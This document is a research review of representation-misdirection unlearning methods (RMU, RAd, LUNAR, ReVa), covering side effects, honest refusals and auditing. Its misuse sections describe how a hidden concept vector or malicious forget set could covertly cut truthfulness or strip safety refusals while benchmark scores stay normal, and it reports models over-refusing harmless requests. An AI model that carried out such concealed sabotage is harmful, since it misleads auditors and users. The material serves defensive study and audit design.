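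The decline seems odd because inference-time steering usually works best near the middle of a network. Deeper layers may separate forget texts from other prompts more cleanly, so less of the shift reaches ordinary questions. Alternatively, too few layers may remain after the shift to turn it into a different answer. Measuring the shift on TruthfulQA questions at each layer would distinguish between these explanations.

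RAb did more general damage in deeper layers. With the truthfulness vector at layer 15, MMLU fell to 40.1, which erased more than half of the above-chance score. Dang and colleagues attribute the greater damage to concepts being more entangled in deeper layers. At layer 30, RAb with a random vector lowered MMLU even more, to 30.9, and the model wrote almost no text that matched the reference answers. That result can't be due to entanglement with truthfulness and is probably due to the very large coefficient of 3,200.

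They also claim that a better probe produces a stronger side effect. Their comparison includes the usual logistic probe trained on smaller samples of the data, ridge regression (another linear classifier), the difference between the average representations of true and untrue answers, and K-means, which groups examples without using the labels. All the runs below use RAd on Zephyr-7B, and the written-answer column averages the four overlap measures.

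| Source of the truthfulness vector | Probe accuracy | Change, written answers | Change, MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 56.0 | +2.8 | +0.7 |
| Logistic, 3% of the data | 56.3 | +10.6 | +3.7 |
| Logistic, 15% | 69.8 | +8.1 | +5.7 |
| Logistic, 30% | 70.0 | +5.0 | +7.9 |
| Logistic, 60% | 72.0 | +0.7 | +4.5 |
| Logistic, 90% | 71.3 | +11.4 | +6.1 |
| Logistic, main experiment | 71.3 | +5.3 | +7.3 |
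| Ridge regression | 72.2 | +7.4 | +2.7 |
| Difference in means | not reported | +4.5 | +5.5 |

The main evidence for the claim is K-means, which has the lowest accuracy and almost no effect on MC2. But the logistic probe trained on 3 per cent of the data is only slightly more accurate than K-means, and it produced one of the largest gains in written answers. It also scored higher on MC2 than ridge regression, the most accurate probe. The pattern is no clearer for RAb, where K-means lowered MC2 by 11.1 points and ridge regression by only 7.1.

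Some of this variation is probably noise. Two logistic probes with the same accuracy, 71.3 per cent, gave gains of 11.4 and 5.3 points in written answers, a gap as large as most of the differences between kinds of probe. Accuracy may also be a poor guide because the probe measures a concept, while the side effect requires changing it, a distinction drawn by Park and colleagues. Someone could obtain a working vector from very little labelled data, but could not tell from its accuracy how much it would change the model.

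### Concepts that move together

Even a vector that changes the intended behaviour may change others. Siu and colleagues call this entanglement and measured it for five methods of inference-time steering. They steered harmfulness, hallucination or bias, then tested the model on 17 datasets. If $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$ and $y'_d$ the score after steering, their measure over the $n$ datasets outside the steered category is

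$$\text{Entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{d}(y'_d-y_d)^2}$$

Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out and gives large changes more weight. If one score out of four falls by 10 points and the others don't change, entanglement is 5, while the average change is 2.5.

The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and in moral and political judgements. Steering a model to comply with harmful requests consistently made it more sycophantic. Reducing one type of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right, so an effect found in one model may be reversed in another. Scores on reasoning tests hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 per cent in every case.

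That last result raises a doubt about the evidence on RAd, because Dang and colleagues judge collateral damage mainly by MMLU, which is closer to the reasoning tests than to the social ones. They tested the models trained with truthfulness, sentiment and refusal vectors on the matching behaviour, but not on the other two. A model could therefore have become more sycophantic as well as more truthful while its MMLU score stayed stable. Siu and colleagues studied steering without training, so their figures may not carry over to RAd, but the partial shift on ordinary prompts is a good reason to check.

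Steering several concepts at once creates further conflicts. In *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, Xiao, Wan and colleagues wanted Llama-2-13B-Chat to correct false premises, decline to take sides and answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Steering worked for each aim alone, but performance on all three fell when they steered for them together. Part of the drop is geometric, because the average of three perpendicular unit vectors has a component of only one-third along each. Two of the aims also conflict, because the researchers counted a refusal as a success when the model should stay neutral but as a failure when the question was harmless.

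They solved this by controlling each behaviour through different attention heads, chosen by testing which ones affected the output. RAd can't currently do this because it trains only MLP matrices. But some pairs of concepts may not conflict. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist (2026)* found destructive interference only between pairs of traits that both had to be steered into the model. Traits that the model already showed by default acted as anchors. Dang and colleagues have not tried a target that combines concepts.

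A single concept vector also affects the quality of the text a model writes. Dang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B compare pairs of outputs for grammar, not factual accuracy. RAd with a concept vector often produced better text than RAd with a random vector on WMDP questions, but it produced worse text on MMLU questions. They suggest that a concept vector moves the representations of forget texts to a region the later layers can still use, but is also entangled with concepts needed for other subjects. The partial shift would explain the MMLU result equally well, since later layers may respond more to a meaningful vector than to random noise.

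The judge's instructions were somewhat inconsistent, because they asked which answer was more grammatical but defined a tie in terms of which was more useful or meaningful. Still, the comparison detects a decline in answer quality that multiple-choice accuracy can miss. Zephyr-7B's MMLU scores with random and truthfulness vectors differed by only a point.

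## Using the target vector to make a model admit what it no longer knows

An RMU model may invent an answer or produce garbled text when asked about a topic it has unlearned. "I don't know" would be a more useful response. To elicit it, LUNAR (2025) and ReVa (2026) replace the random target with activations taken from a model that is declining to answer.

### LUNAR: from answered questions to declined ones

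Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, start from prompts that a model already declines. Some are harmful requests, which a safety-trained model refuses. Others are 200 questions that GPT-4 helped to write about imaginary countries, creatures and laws, to which the model replies with an apology. The researchers average the MLP's output at one layer over these reference prompts, $D_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract its average over the forget set, $D_f$:

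$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}h_{\text{ref}}(x)-\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}h_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

The target for each forget text is its original activation plus $r$. This is RAd's target with $r$ in place of $c\,w$, so there is no coefficient to choose. Averaged over the forget set, the targets equal the average activation of the declined prompts, which lies in a region the later layers already handle. LUNAR should therefore depend less than RAd on disrupting the later layers and more on the model's existing tendency to decline.

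To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues measure how similar the model's replies are to example sentences that apologise for not having the information. They then subtract the replies' similarity to sentences that give irrelevant reasons, such as danger or ethics, because ethics is the wrong reason for a model to give when it withholds a contract's date.

Training changes only the down-projection at the chosen layer. That matrix acts linearly, so for squared distances the best weights have a formula:

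$$\hat W=(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top A$$

Each row of $H$ is the input to the matrix for one token of a forget or retain text, and the corresponding row of $A$ is the desired output. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. Inverting such a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use gradient descent in practice.

The formula also reveals what the training builds. Let $W_0$ be the original matrix and $s$ a column with 1 for every forget token and 0 for every retain token. The desired outputs are then $A=HW_0+s\,r^\top$, and with $\lambda=0$ the solution becomes

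$$\hat W=W_0+v\,r^\top,\qquad v=(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top s$$

The vector $v$ is a linear detector, fitted to give 1 on the forget set and 0 on the retain set. A token with input $h$ moves by $(h^\top v)\,r$, so a harmless question for which the detector gives 0.3 moves 30 per cent of the way toward being declined. Shen and colleagues point out that a closed-form solution guarantees convergence, but not that one linear detector can separate the two sets.

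### What LUNAR achieves

The main tests use invented facts, which the researchers first teach the model by fine-tuning. PISTOL covers 20 contracts between fictitious parties and TOFU covers 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions on each contract or author. One PISTOL question asks for the effective date of a contract between Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA. The correct answer is 06-02-1998. After unlearning with NPO, Llama2-7B answers 05-09-2019. After DPO, it says it isn't sure what the user is asking. After LUNAR, it says it cannot determine the date of the contract between those two companies.

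The Deviation Score combines forgetting and retention. It uses ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer, and measures the distance from perfect scores of 0 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set:

$$\text{DS}=100\sqrt{\text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}}^2+(1-\text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

For LUNAR on Llama2-7B, the PISTOL scores are 0.007 and 0.922, so the result is $100\sqrt{0.007^2+0.078^2}\approx7.8$. Lower is better.

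| Llama2-7B | PISTOL, forget | PISTOL, retain | PISTOL, Deviation Score | PISTOL, similarity to a good refusal | TOFU, Deviation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.341 | 1.000 | 34.1 | 0.355 | 31.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.507 | 0.866 | 52.4 | 0.353 | 40.7 |
| NPO | 0.380 | 0.882 | 39.8 | 0.352 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 0.200 | 0.890 | 22.8 | 0.524 | 15.2 |
| LUNAR | 0.007 | 0.922 | 7.8 | 0.677 | 14.9 |

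Shen and colleagues claim that LUNAR improves on other methods by 2.9 to 11.7 times on PISTOL. The lower figure compares it with DPO on Llama2-7B (22.8 against 7.8), and the higher one with a variant of gradient ascent on Gemma-7B (73.5 against 6.3). On TOFU, LUNAR and DPO score about the same on Llama2-7B. The researchers explain that TOFU's correct answers are longer and that LUNAR's refusals repeat words from the question, which ROUGE counts as remembered. That seems right, but it means the score depends heavily on wording. A refusal shares almost no words with a date, so PISTOL favours any method that refuses.

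The similarity scores also flatter LUNAR somewhat, because the researchers chose its layer by a very similar measure.

The retrained model does badly on both measures. Although it has never read the contract, it guesses 05-09-2002 when asked for the date. LUNAR does better than retraining only if the aim is an honest reply. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), who include LUNAR's first author, argue in *TULIP* that unlearning should make a model behave as if it had never met the data, and that refusals depart from this goal. A model unlearned with their method often gives the same invented name for a forgotten author as a retrained model does. This approach has some merit for privacy requests, because if a model guesses about most strangers but declines to discuss one person, the refusal suggests that somebody had that person's records removed. For a question about a drug or a virus, however,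 a confident invention is plainly worse than a refusal.

LUNAR also did less well on forgetting in their retest. On Zephyr-7B, with retain texts on the same subject as the forget texts, LUNAR lowered WMDP biology accuracy only from 64.7 to 55.3 per cent, while RMU lowered it to 45.2. LUNAR removed about a quarter of the above-chance score and RMU about half. On cybersecurity, LUNAR lowered accuracy by only two points. The forget set here consists of papers and code, while the test consists of questions, so a detector fitted to one may respond weakly to the other. The four-option test also gives the model no way to decline, so a model that would refuse in conversation can still rank the right letter highest.

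Free-text answers were uneven too. In the sample TOFU replies that Kim and colleagues print, one LUNAR reply states that the author's name is not provided, another gives the correct first name, and a third uses the name "Author1".

### Defining and measuring honest unlearning

Gu and colleagues define honest unlearning by two conditions. On the retain set, the model should remain useful and honest. On the forget set, it should lose the knowledge, acknowledge this, and stay consistent when asked again. A model fails the second condition if it confidently reproduces the facts it was meant to forget, makes up substitutes, or admits ignorance once and then answers a rephrased question.

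Their rejection rate is the share of forget-set questions that the model declines or answers with uncertainty. After each refusal, they ask, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The stability score is the share of these refusals that the model maintains. Multiplying the two gives the rejection rate after two rounds. With ReVa, for example, Zephyr-7B declines 60.86 per cent of the questions and maintains 74.66 per cent of those refusals, so it declines about 45.4 per cent of the questions both times.

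They applied these and other measures to nine unlearning methods, using the WMDP biology material. No method met the definition, and different families of methods failed in different ways. A method that trains the model to reply "I don't know" left the knowledge in place. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on WMDP biology was 70.7 per cent afterwards, compared with 71.1 before. Four of the five methods based on gradient ascent, including NPO, severely damaged Zephyr-7B. It then followed none of the test's instructions and answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, down from 1,591.

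These ruined models still appeared to admit ignorance on multiple-choice questions, because they avoided the first four letters whatever the fifth option said. When the fifth option was "I don't know", they chose it far more often than other models did. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with "I like the weather in California", the models chose that about as often. After the researchers shuffled the options, NPO's rate fell to 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

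RMU did best overall because it removed the hazardous knowledge while leaving 1,597 general-knowledge answers correct. But it declined only 1.4 per cent of the forget-set questions, and similar methods had poor rejection rates even when the prompt instructed the model to refuse if unsure. RMU's loss has no term that rewards the model for detecting that knowledge is missing, and the later layers, which earlier training shaped to answer questions, still produce text in the form of an answer.

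### ReVa: a refusal target in a second stage

ReVa, the remedy that Gu and colleagues propose, begins with 20 questions that nobody could answer from training data, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a John Smith born on 15 March 1990 in Springfield, Illinois. The researchers give the model a long system prompt with instructions to admit ignorance. They record the activation at the last token before the reply and average it over the 20 questions.

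The resulting vector, $r$, is cruder than LUNAR's. LUNAR subtracts the average for the forget set, which removes whatever the two kinds of text have in common. ReVa skips this subtraction, so $r$ also reflects the chat format and the long instruction. Training then pushes the representation of every token in the biology papers toward $0.8\,r$, with Wikitext as the retain set and RMU's usual retain weight of 1,200.

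ReVa is a second stage of training, which Gu and colleagues describe as fine-tuning for a model already unlearned with RMU. *Beyond forgetting*, by Dang and colleagues, instead calls it a variant of RMU whose target is a refusal direction. The loss does have RMU's form, with $r$ in place of the random vector, but the forgetting comes from the random target in the first stage. When Gu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained the original Zephyr-7B at layer 18, WMDP biology accuracy stayed at 64.7 per cent and the model declined only 2.4 per cent of the questions. ReVa is therefore not an example of one concept vector producing both forgetting and a side effect.

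Gu and colleagues say that without the first stage the method leads to "only superficial refusal", but their figures show hardly any refusal. The target may be too short. RMU fails in Zephyr-7B's deeper layers when its target isn't longer than the activations there, and $0.8\,r$ is shorter than the average activation it comes from. The first stage may also make the second one easier. After RMU, the model gives biology texts unusual activations from layer 7 onward, so the matrix at layer 18 only has to connect these easily recognised activations to a refusal.

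They chose layer 18 after trying four layers. At layer 15, the model refused slightly more questions the first time, but it refused only 41.8 per cent both times, compared with 45.4 per cent at layer 18 and 25.0 per cent at layer 24. The table compares the layer-18 model with alternatives on Zephyr-7B. BLUR is a version of RMU that balances forgetting and retention differently, and "refusal training" means fine-tuning on written refusals.

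| Method | Declined once (%) | Declined twice (%) | Chose "I don't know" in multiple choice (%) | Followed instructions (%) | General-knowledge answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 99.0 | 1,591 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 98.4 | 1,597 |
| BLUR | 8.8 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 98.4 | 1,560 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4 | 26.2 | 19.3 | 86.8 | 1,512 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 | 7.2 | 94.6 | 1,592 |
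| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 | 9.2 | not reported | not reported |

Refusal training and ReVa produce about the same number of first refusals, but ReVa's refusals last longer, and it harms the model's other abilities less. ReVa is also much faster, taking about six minutes on two graphics processors.

However, the follow-up question takes a "Yes" or "No" answer, and "Yes" counts as maintaining the refusal, so a model that had merely become more inclined to say yes would score well. The measure of honesty on the retain set has the same flaw. It is the share of "Yes" answers the model gives when asked whether its own earlier answer was reasonable. ReVa scored 91.0 per cent and RMU 89.6 per cent.

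A longer test avoids most of this problem by using natural rephrasings over five rounds. ReVa's rejection rate fell from 64.0 per cent in the first round to 51.5, 41.2, 31.8 and finally 25.5. Repeated rephrasing, without any jailbreak, thus removed three-fifths of the refusals. Gu and colleagues ran this test only on ReVa, so we don't know how much faster the other methods' rejection rates would have fallen.

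### Self-knowledge or a trained response

A model with self-knowledge would decline only the questions it can't answer. The LUNAR and ReVa losses have no term for this distinction, and both methods treat every forget text the same way, whether or not the model still holds the facts in it. By changing a single matrix, LUNAR can make Llama2-7B claim not to know common facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, which is hard to describe as the model discovering a gap in its knowledge.

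The multiple-choice results for ReVa support the same conclusion. The model declines to answer about 61 per cent of the questions in conversation, but chooses "I don't know" for only 7.2 per cent when offered it as an option. Another table in the paper gives 3.2 per cent, and 3.5 per cent for an irrelevant sentence in the same position. With RMU alone, the model chooses "I don't know" slightly more often, at 8.8 per cent. If the model had an internal estimate of its own ignorance, that estimate ought to affect its answers in both formats. A learned link between the topic and a form of reply would explain the difference.

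The refusals are more than a fixed phrase attached to particular words. ReVa's training contains no written refusals, and a model trained with it is more likely to keep refusing when questioned a second time than one trained on written refusals. LUNAR's replies name the contract or author asked about. But both observations fit a model that has entered its ordinary refusing state, which the researchers selected as the target, and they do little to explain why it entered that state.

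A direct test would compare the model's refusals with its knowledge, question by question. If refusals reflect missing knowledge, the model should decline biology questions more often when its multiple-choice answer is wrong than when it is right. It should also start to admit ignorance about subjects outside the forget set that it never knew. Neither paper reports these comparisons. The cause of a correct warning may not matter to many users, but it does matter when the model gives a warning where none is warranted.

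### Answerable questions

The detector in LUNAR's closed-form solution should make the model refuse some harmless questions, and the retain scores do not rule this out. On PISTOL, Llama2-7B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B score 0.92, 1.00 and 0.94. These questions come from the retain set used in training, so training protects them most directly. After the researchers removed a second contract, LUNAR's scores fell to 0.85, 0.82 and 0.78, while most of the older methods collapsed.

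Kim and colleagues found a larger drop in performance on Llama-3.1-8B with TOFU. Their score measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, averaged over questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts. With 5 per cent of the authors removed, LUNAR scored 0.84, against 0.94 for both RMU and a model never trained on the removed data. The difference could come from wrong answers or from refusals of questions the model should still answer. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues count how many of the errors were refusals.

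ReVa does better here. It gets five fewer general-knowledge questions right than RMU and follows instructions 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 98.4 for RMU. It doesn't refuse every harmless request, whereas Llama-3-8B did after RAd with a refusal vector. Several differences could explain this, including ReVa's shorter target vector, its later layer and the detector that RMU has already built.

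The harder cases are harmless questions close to the forgotten topic, such as how a vaccine works. RMU already cuts accuracy on introductory virology to chance, and adding ReVa would presumably turn some of the wrong answers into refusals. A refusal is better for a student than an invented answer, but the student still does not get the right one. MMLU cannot measure this change because it scores a letter choice even when the model would have declined to answer.

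### One vector or two separate jobs

The evidence so far favours removing knowledge and teaching the model to admit ignorance in separate steps, although the argument for a meaningful target is that one training run can do both. ReVa needs RMU first, while LUNAR works in one step but produces much less forgetting on WMDP. A company that runs the model on its own servers could more simply put a topic detector in front of it, return a fixed refusal to flagged questions, and adjust the threshold whenever harmless questions set it off. Neither paper compares its method with this. Building the refusal into the weights makes more sense when the developer plans to release them, since users can easily leave out a separate filter.

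Higher truthfulness or weaker stereotyping could also come as a by-product of forgetting. But Dang and colleagues raised TruthfulQA scores by inference-time steering as well as by RAd, so a developer could run RMU for the hazardous topic and steer for truthfulness separately. Steering has to be applied whenever the model runs, but the developer can weaken it or switch it off. In RAd, one coefficient sets the strength of both effects, so reducing an unwanted change in behaviour may bring back some of the hazardous knowledge. A fair comparison would match the two approaches on WMDP and MMLU and then measure truthfulness, bias and unrelated behaviours. Without that comparison, there is little evidence that RAd is better, or even more efficient.

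### Unlearning a copy to create uncertainty

Another proposal uses unlearning to measure the confidence of a model that keeps all its knowledge. A developer can train a probe on a model's activations to estimate whether its answer is correct. The probe needs examples of both right and wrong answers, but strong models get most of the available questions right. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) therefore damage a copy of the model so that it becomes unsure about easy questions. They train the probe on the copy and then apply it to the original.

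RMU played only a small part in this work. In a pilot on Llama-3.2-3B with 400 questions, Hager and colleagues measured calibration error, the typical gap between a probe's confidence and how often the model is right. The error was 0.230 for a probe trained on the unmodified model, 0.172 with RMU and 0.077 with gradient ascent. RMU did not improve the probe's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, which fell from 0.687 to 0.679 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

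The main experiments used gradient ascent and compared it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the copy's attention layers. On hard questions, dropout beat the ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings and gradient ascent beat it in 10, on a score that combines calibration and ranking. Dropout also needs far less computation, but gradient ascent usually did better on easy questions.

RMU's weak result is unsurprising. The probe transfers to the original model only if artificial uncertainty resembles real uncertainty, and a long random vector pushes activations into regions they never reach in the original model. A target taken from questions on which the model is really uncertain, as in LUNAR, might resemble real uncertainty better, but the method is meant to avoid having to find such questions. Questions about the imaginary countries would not solve this either, because a question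 with no answer differs from one whose answer the model has not learned. Hager and colleagues found that probes trained on unanswerable questions did not detect ordinary ignorance.

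## Misuse, and what an audit would have to check

Dang and colleagues warn that the training used to make a model forget hazardous knowledge could also make it less truthful or suppress its safety behaviour, and they call their methods "dual-use". They also tested a vector for stereotyping, which someone could use to try to make a model more biased. If a company announced that such a model had forgotten how to make a biological weapon, customers would assume it was safer. The WMDP score would still correctly show that the model had stopped answering questions about weapons.

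### Developers, suppliers and accidents

A developer could cause such a change on purpose by choosing a concept vector, then publish the WMDP and MMLU scores without mentioning the vector.

A supplier could cause a side behaviour without the developer's knowledge. Forget sets take a lot of work to compile, so a developer may take one from somebody else, along with a ready-made target vector. Tampering is easier to hide in the vector than in the forget set, because people can read the forget texts, but nobody can tell by reading a list of 4,096 numbers whether it is random or points away from truthfulness.

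Unlearning can damage a capability by accident, which seems to have happened in one of the random-vector runs in *Beyond forgetting*. Before unlearning, Mistral-7B correctly labelled 89.8 per cent of positive film reviews. After RAd with a random vector, it labelled only 6.1 per cent correctly, because 93.2 per cent of its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". In another random-vector run, tested on negative reviews, only 0.5 per cent of the answers were invalid. MMLU was 51.3 in the broken run and 55.9 in the other, and few people who saw that gap would think to test how the model labels film reviews.

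A forget set can also cause damage even when no one intends it. *Confess What You Know* (2026) warns that forget sets often don't match what a model has memorised, which makes unlearning unstable and lowers general performance.

### What the method adds to ordinary fine-tuning

Anyone who controls a model's training can already make it less truthful by fine-tuning it on false answers. Representation misdirection gives that person little new power but makes the change easier to hide. A colleague or auditor might find the file of false answers that fine-tuning requires, whereas with RAd the only incriminating item is the vector. The developer can also plausibly attribute a change in the model's behaviour to unlearning.

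The table below can help check whether the usual scores would reveal the change. It compares some of the larger shifts that Dang and colleagues report with the scores of a benign alternative, RAd with a random vector on the same model.

| Run | Change in behaviour (per cent) | MMLU | MMLU, random RAd | WMDP | WMDP, random RAd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RAd, refusal | harmless requests refused: 3.8 to 100 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 31.8 | 34.0 |
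| Zephyr-7B, RAd, positive sentiment | negative reviews called positive: 13.3 to 44.9 | 54.8 | 55.8 | 26.5 | 25.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, RAd, negative sentiment | positive reviews called negative: 4.3 to 26.5 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, RAb, truthfulness | TruthfulQA (MC2) score: 55.0 to 40.0 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 32.9 | 25.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, RAb, refusal | harmful requests refused: 90.3 to 49.0 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 36.8 | 26.0 |
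| Llama-3-8B, RAb, refusal | harmful requests refused: 98.1 to 1.9 | 55.1 | 62.7 | 38.4 | 34.0 |

An auditor could not detect misuse in the RAd runs from the two scores. MMLU is within a point of the innocent run, and the innocent runs on Zephyr-7B range from 52.7 to 56.4. MMLU falls several points from the base model, as it does with a random vector. A buyer would attribute the drop to unlearning, since gradient ascent lowers scores on the same test by 4 to 6 per cent.

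RAb is easier to spot because the runs that made a model less truthful or less willing to refuse also left WMDP 4 to 11 points above the innocent run, and two of them lowered MMLU considerably more. To a buyer, this would look like bad unlearning, which is a reason to choose another model but not to suspect sabotage. An auditor shouldn't rely on these score changes, because RAd can also push behaviour in an unwelcome direction with almost no effect on either score, as it did in the negative-sentiment run.

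The risk is smaller than the table suggests. The most extreme changes are obvious in use. Users would quickly notice that Llama-3-8B now refuses even harmless requests, such as one for a recipe, and any developer who runs a standard safety test would notice that refusals had disappeared. The refusal score also overstates the danger because it is based only on whether the output contains stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", so a model that replies to a harmful request with nonsense counts as not refusing. Dang and colleagues also caution that their results don't establish reliable control over arbitrary concepts in every model.

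For an auditor, changes that seem less worrying in a demonstration, such as a 15-point drop in truthfulness, would matter more in practice because they are too small for a user to notice in a few conversations.

### When a model unlearns its refusals

Work on refusals shows how far the effects of a narrow intervention can spread. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated prompts. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether unlearning could have a similar effect. They collected a model's own refusals in one area, used NPO to make them less likely, and measured how often the model still refused prompts in seven areas. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on compliant answers from other models.

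The table gives their refusal scores when the targeted area was safety. In the runs with extra retain data, they also trained the model to keep refusing in the other areas.

| Model and training | Safety (target) | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 59.1 |
| Mistral-7B, unlearning | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 58.0 |
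| Mistral-7B, fine-tuning | 25.8 | 17.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 56.9 |
| Mistral-7B, unlearning with extra retain data | 40.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 94.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 98.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unlearning | 18.3 | 13.0 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 13.2 | 5.0 | 34.5 | 62.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unlearning with extra retain data | 16.1 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 70.2 |

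Qwen2.5-7B lost most of its refusals on cybersecurity and over a third of those on bias, while its MMLU score changed by 0.2 points. The score stayed steady partly because the researchers kept only checkpoints that lost less than 3 per cent on five MMLU subjects. But a developer would choose a checkpoint in much the same way, so the result is realistic.

The effects of fine-tuning spread about as widely as those of unlearning, which supports the view that unlearning adds little power. Fine-tuning also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by six points, so unlearning was less noticeable in that comparison. With the extra retain data, Mistral-7B regained all of its lost refusals on cybersecurity but less than a third of those on bias.

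The spread was much narrower when the target was cybersecurity. Mistral-7B's safety score fell from 94 to 64, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 98 to 91. Mushtaq and colleagues found a matching pattern in Mistral-7B before any training. The model's concept vector for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety prompts, and its vector for safety overlapped with all the other areas. Two interventions are too few to establish a rule, but the overlap could help an auditor decide what to test first.

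The term "emergent misalignment" overstates these results, since the study measured refusals rather than malice. Because NPO trained directly on refusals, whereas RMU trains on biology papers, the experiment doesn't show that removing knowledge weakens refusal.

The wider evidence on emergent misalignment is also disputed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The rapid recovery reported in earlier work largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more "evil" when the test prompt was closer to the training data in the base model's representation space. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations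 of model and dataset. This finding resembles the account of RAd in which prompts shift further the more they overlap with the forget texts, and it suggests that auditors should include test prompts close to the forget set.

### Forget sets from untrusted sources

Some developers may accept removal requests from the public, and several studies have examined what a malicious request could do. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Is Not an Option*, tested requests that looked legitimate but weakened a model's safety training. Harmfulness scores for a LLaMA model rose by an average factor of 11 across four unlearning methods, and a Phi model's rate of unsafe responses rose by a factor of 61.8. GPT-4o, which they accessed through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, had a 2.21-fold rise in its harmfulness score. The increase was consistent across the three models, though ratios like these can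 look dramatic when the starting value is low.

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, studied unlearning requests that make a model fail whenever a prompt contains certain common words. They scored how much of the correct answer the model reproduced, from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B after NPO, the score on prompts with those words was 0.732 with an honest request and 0.217 with a malicious one. On ordinary test prompts, the score was 0.734 with the honest request and 0.765 with the malicious one, so a standard evaluation would have rated the sabotaged model slightly higher. For Mistral-7B, the score on prompts with the chosen words fell further, from 0.556 to 0.012.

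Filtering out unusual forget texts helped only a little. Averaged over three unlearning methods, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.336 with the filter, about half its score after an honest request. A better defence was to train the model on prompts that mix forgotten and ordinary material, so that it learned to answer the ordinary part. This brought Llama-3.1-8B back to normal but restored Mistral-7B to only a little over half its normal score. Ren and colleagues did not test RMU, but it is probably vulnerable too, because Dang and colleagues had already found that words from the forget set disturb RMU models on unrelated questions.

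Rejecting imperfect forget sets would not solve the problem. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that unlearning still works when the texts are incomplete, rewritten or watermarked. This tolerance helps people who make honest requests, but the paper warns that attackers could also exploit it.

### Testing behaviour before and after

The simplest check is to run the same behavioural tests on the base model and the unlearned one. These should at least cover truthfulness, refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, sentiment and bias. The 17 datasets that Siu and colleagues assembled for inference-time steering would be a good start. Besides harmfulness, bias and hallucination, they cover less obvious behaviours, such as favouring particular brands, prolonging conversations unnecessarily and subtly changing the meaning of a user's opinion when rephrasing it.

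Even this collection has no test of sentiment classification or output language, two of the behaviours that *Beyond forgetting* set out to change. An auditor also can't test for a concept that nobody has thought of. Tests on ordinary prompts would miss the kind of sabotage that Ren and colleagues studied, so the auditor should repeat some tests with words from the forget set added to the prompts.

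An audit that searches for failures automatically depends less on a fixed list. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write valid questions that an unlearned model answers badly. They report that up to 98.7 per cent of the resulting questions drew extremely poor answers, although the original model could answer them. That figure is a poor measure of how common such failures are, because they kept only questions that had received the worst possible rating during the search. A more informative figure is 75.2 per cent, for harmless questions built from keywords in the forget set without feedback from the unlearned model.

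The search looks for irrelevant or garbled answers, so it would miss fluent but false answers and polite refusals unless the auditor changed what it rewards. Repair was also difficult, because when Ko and colleagues added the questions the model had failed to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new failures appeared elsewhere.

### Recovering the target vector

An auditor with the weights of both models can look for the target vector by running both on the forget texts and subtracting their activations at the layer where unlearning took place. After RAd, the average difference should point along this vector, even if the developer never disclosed it. Dang and colleagues estimated a direction of this kind when they attacked their own models. After RAb, the differences can partly cancel when averaged, so the auditor should instead look for the line along which they vary most.

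The auditor can then compare the recovered direction with known concept vectors. Unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a space this large, so a cosine of 0.5 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A low cosine is weaker evidence, because the auditor may not have a vector for the relevant concept, or may have estimated it from different texts. Vectors from other models are unlikely to help, since Li, Dai and colleagues found no general direction for misalignment that transferred from one fine-tuned model to another.

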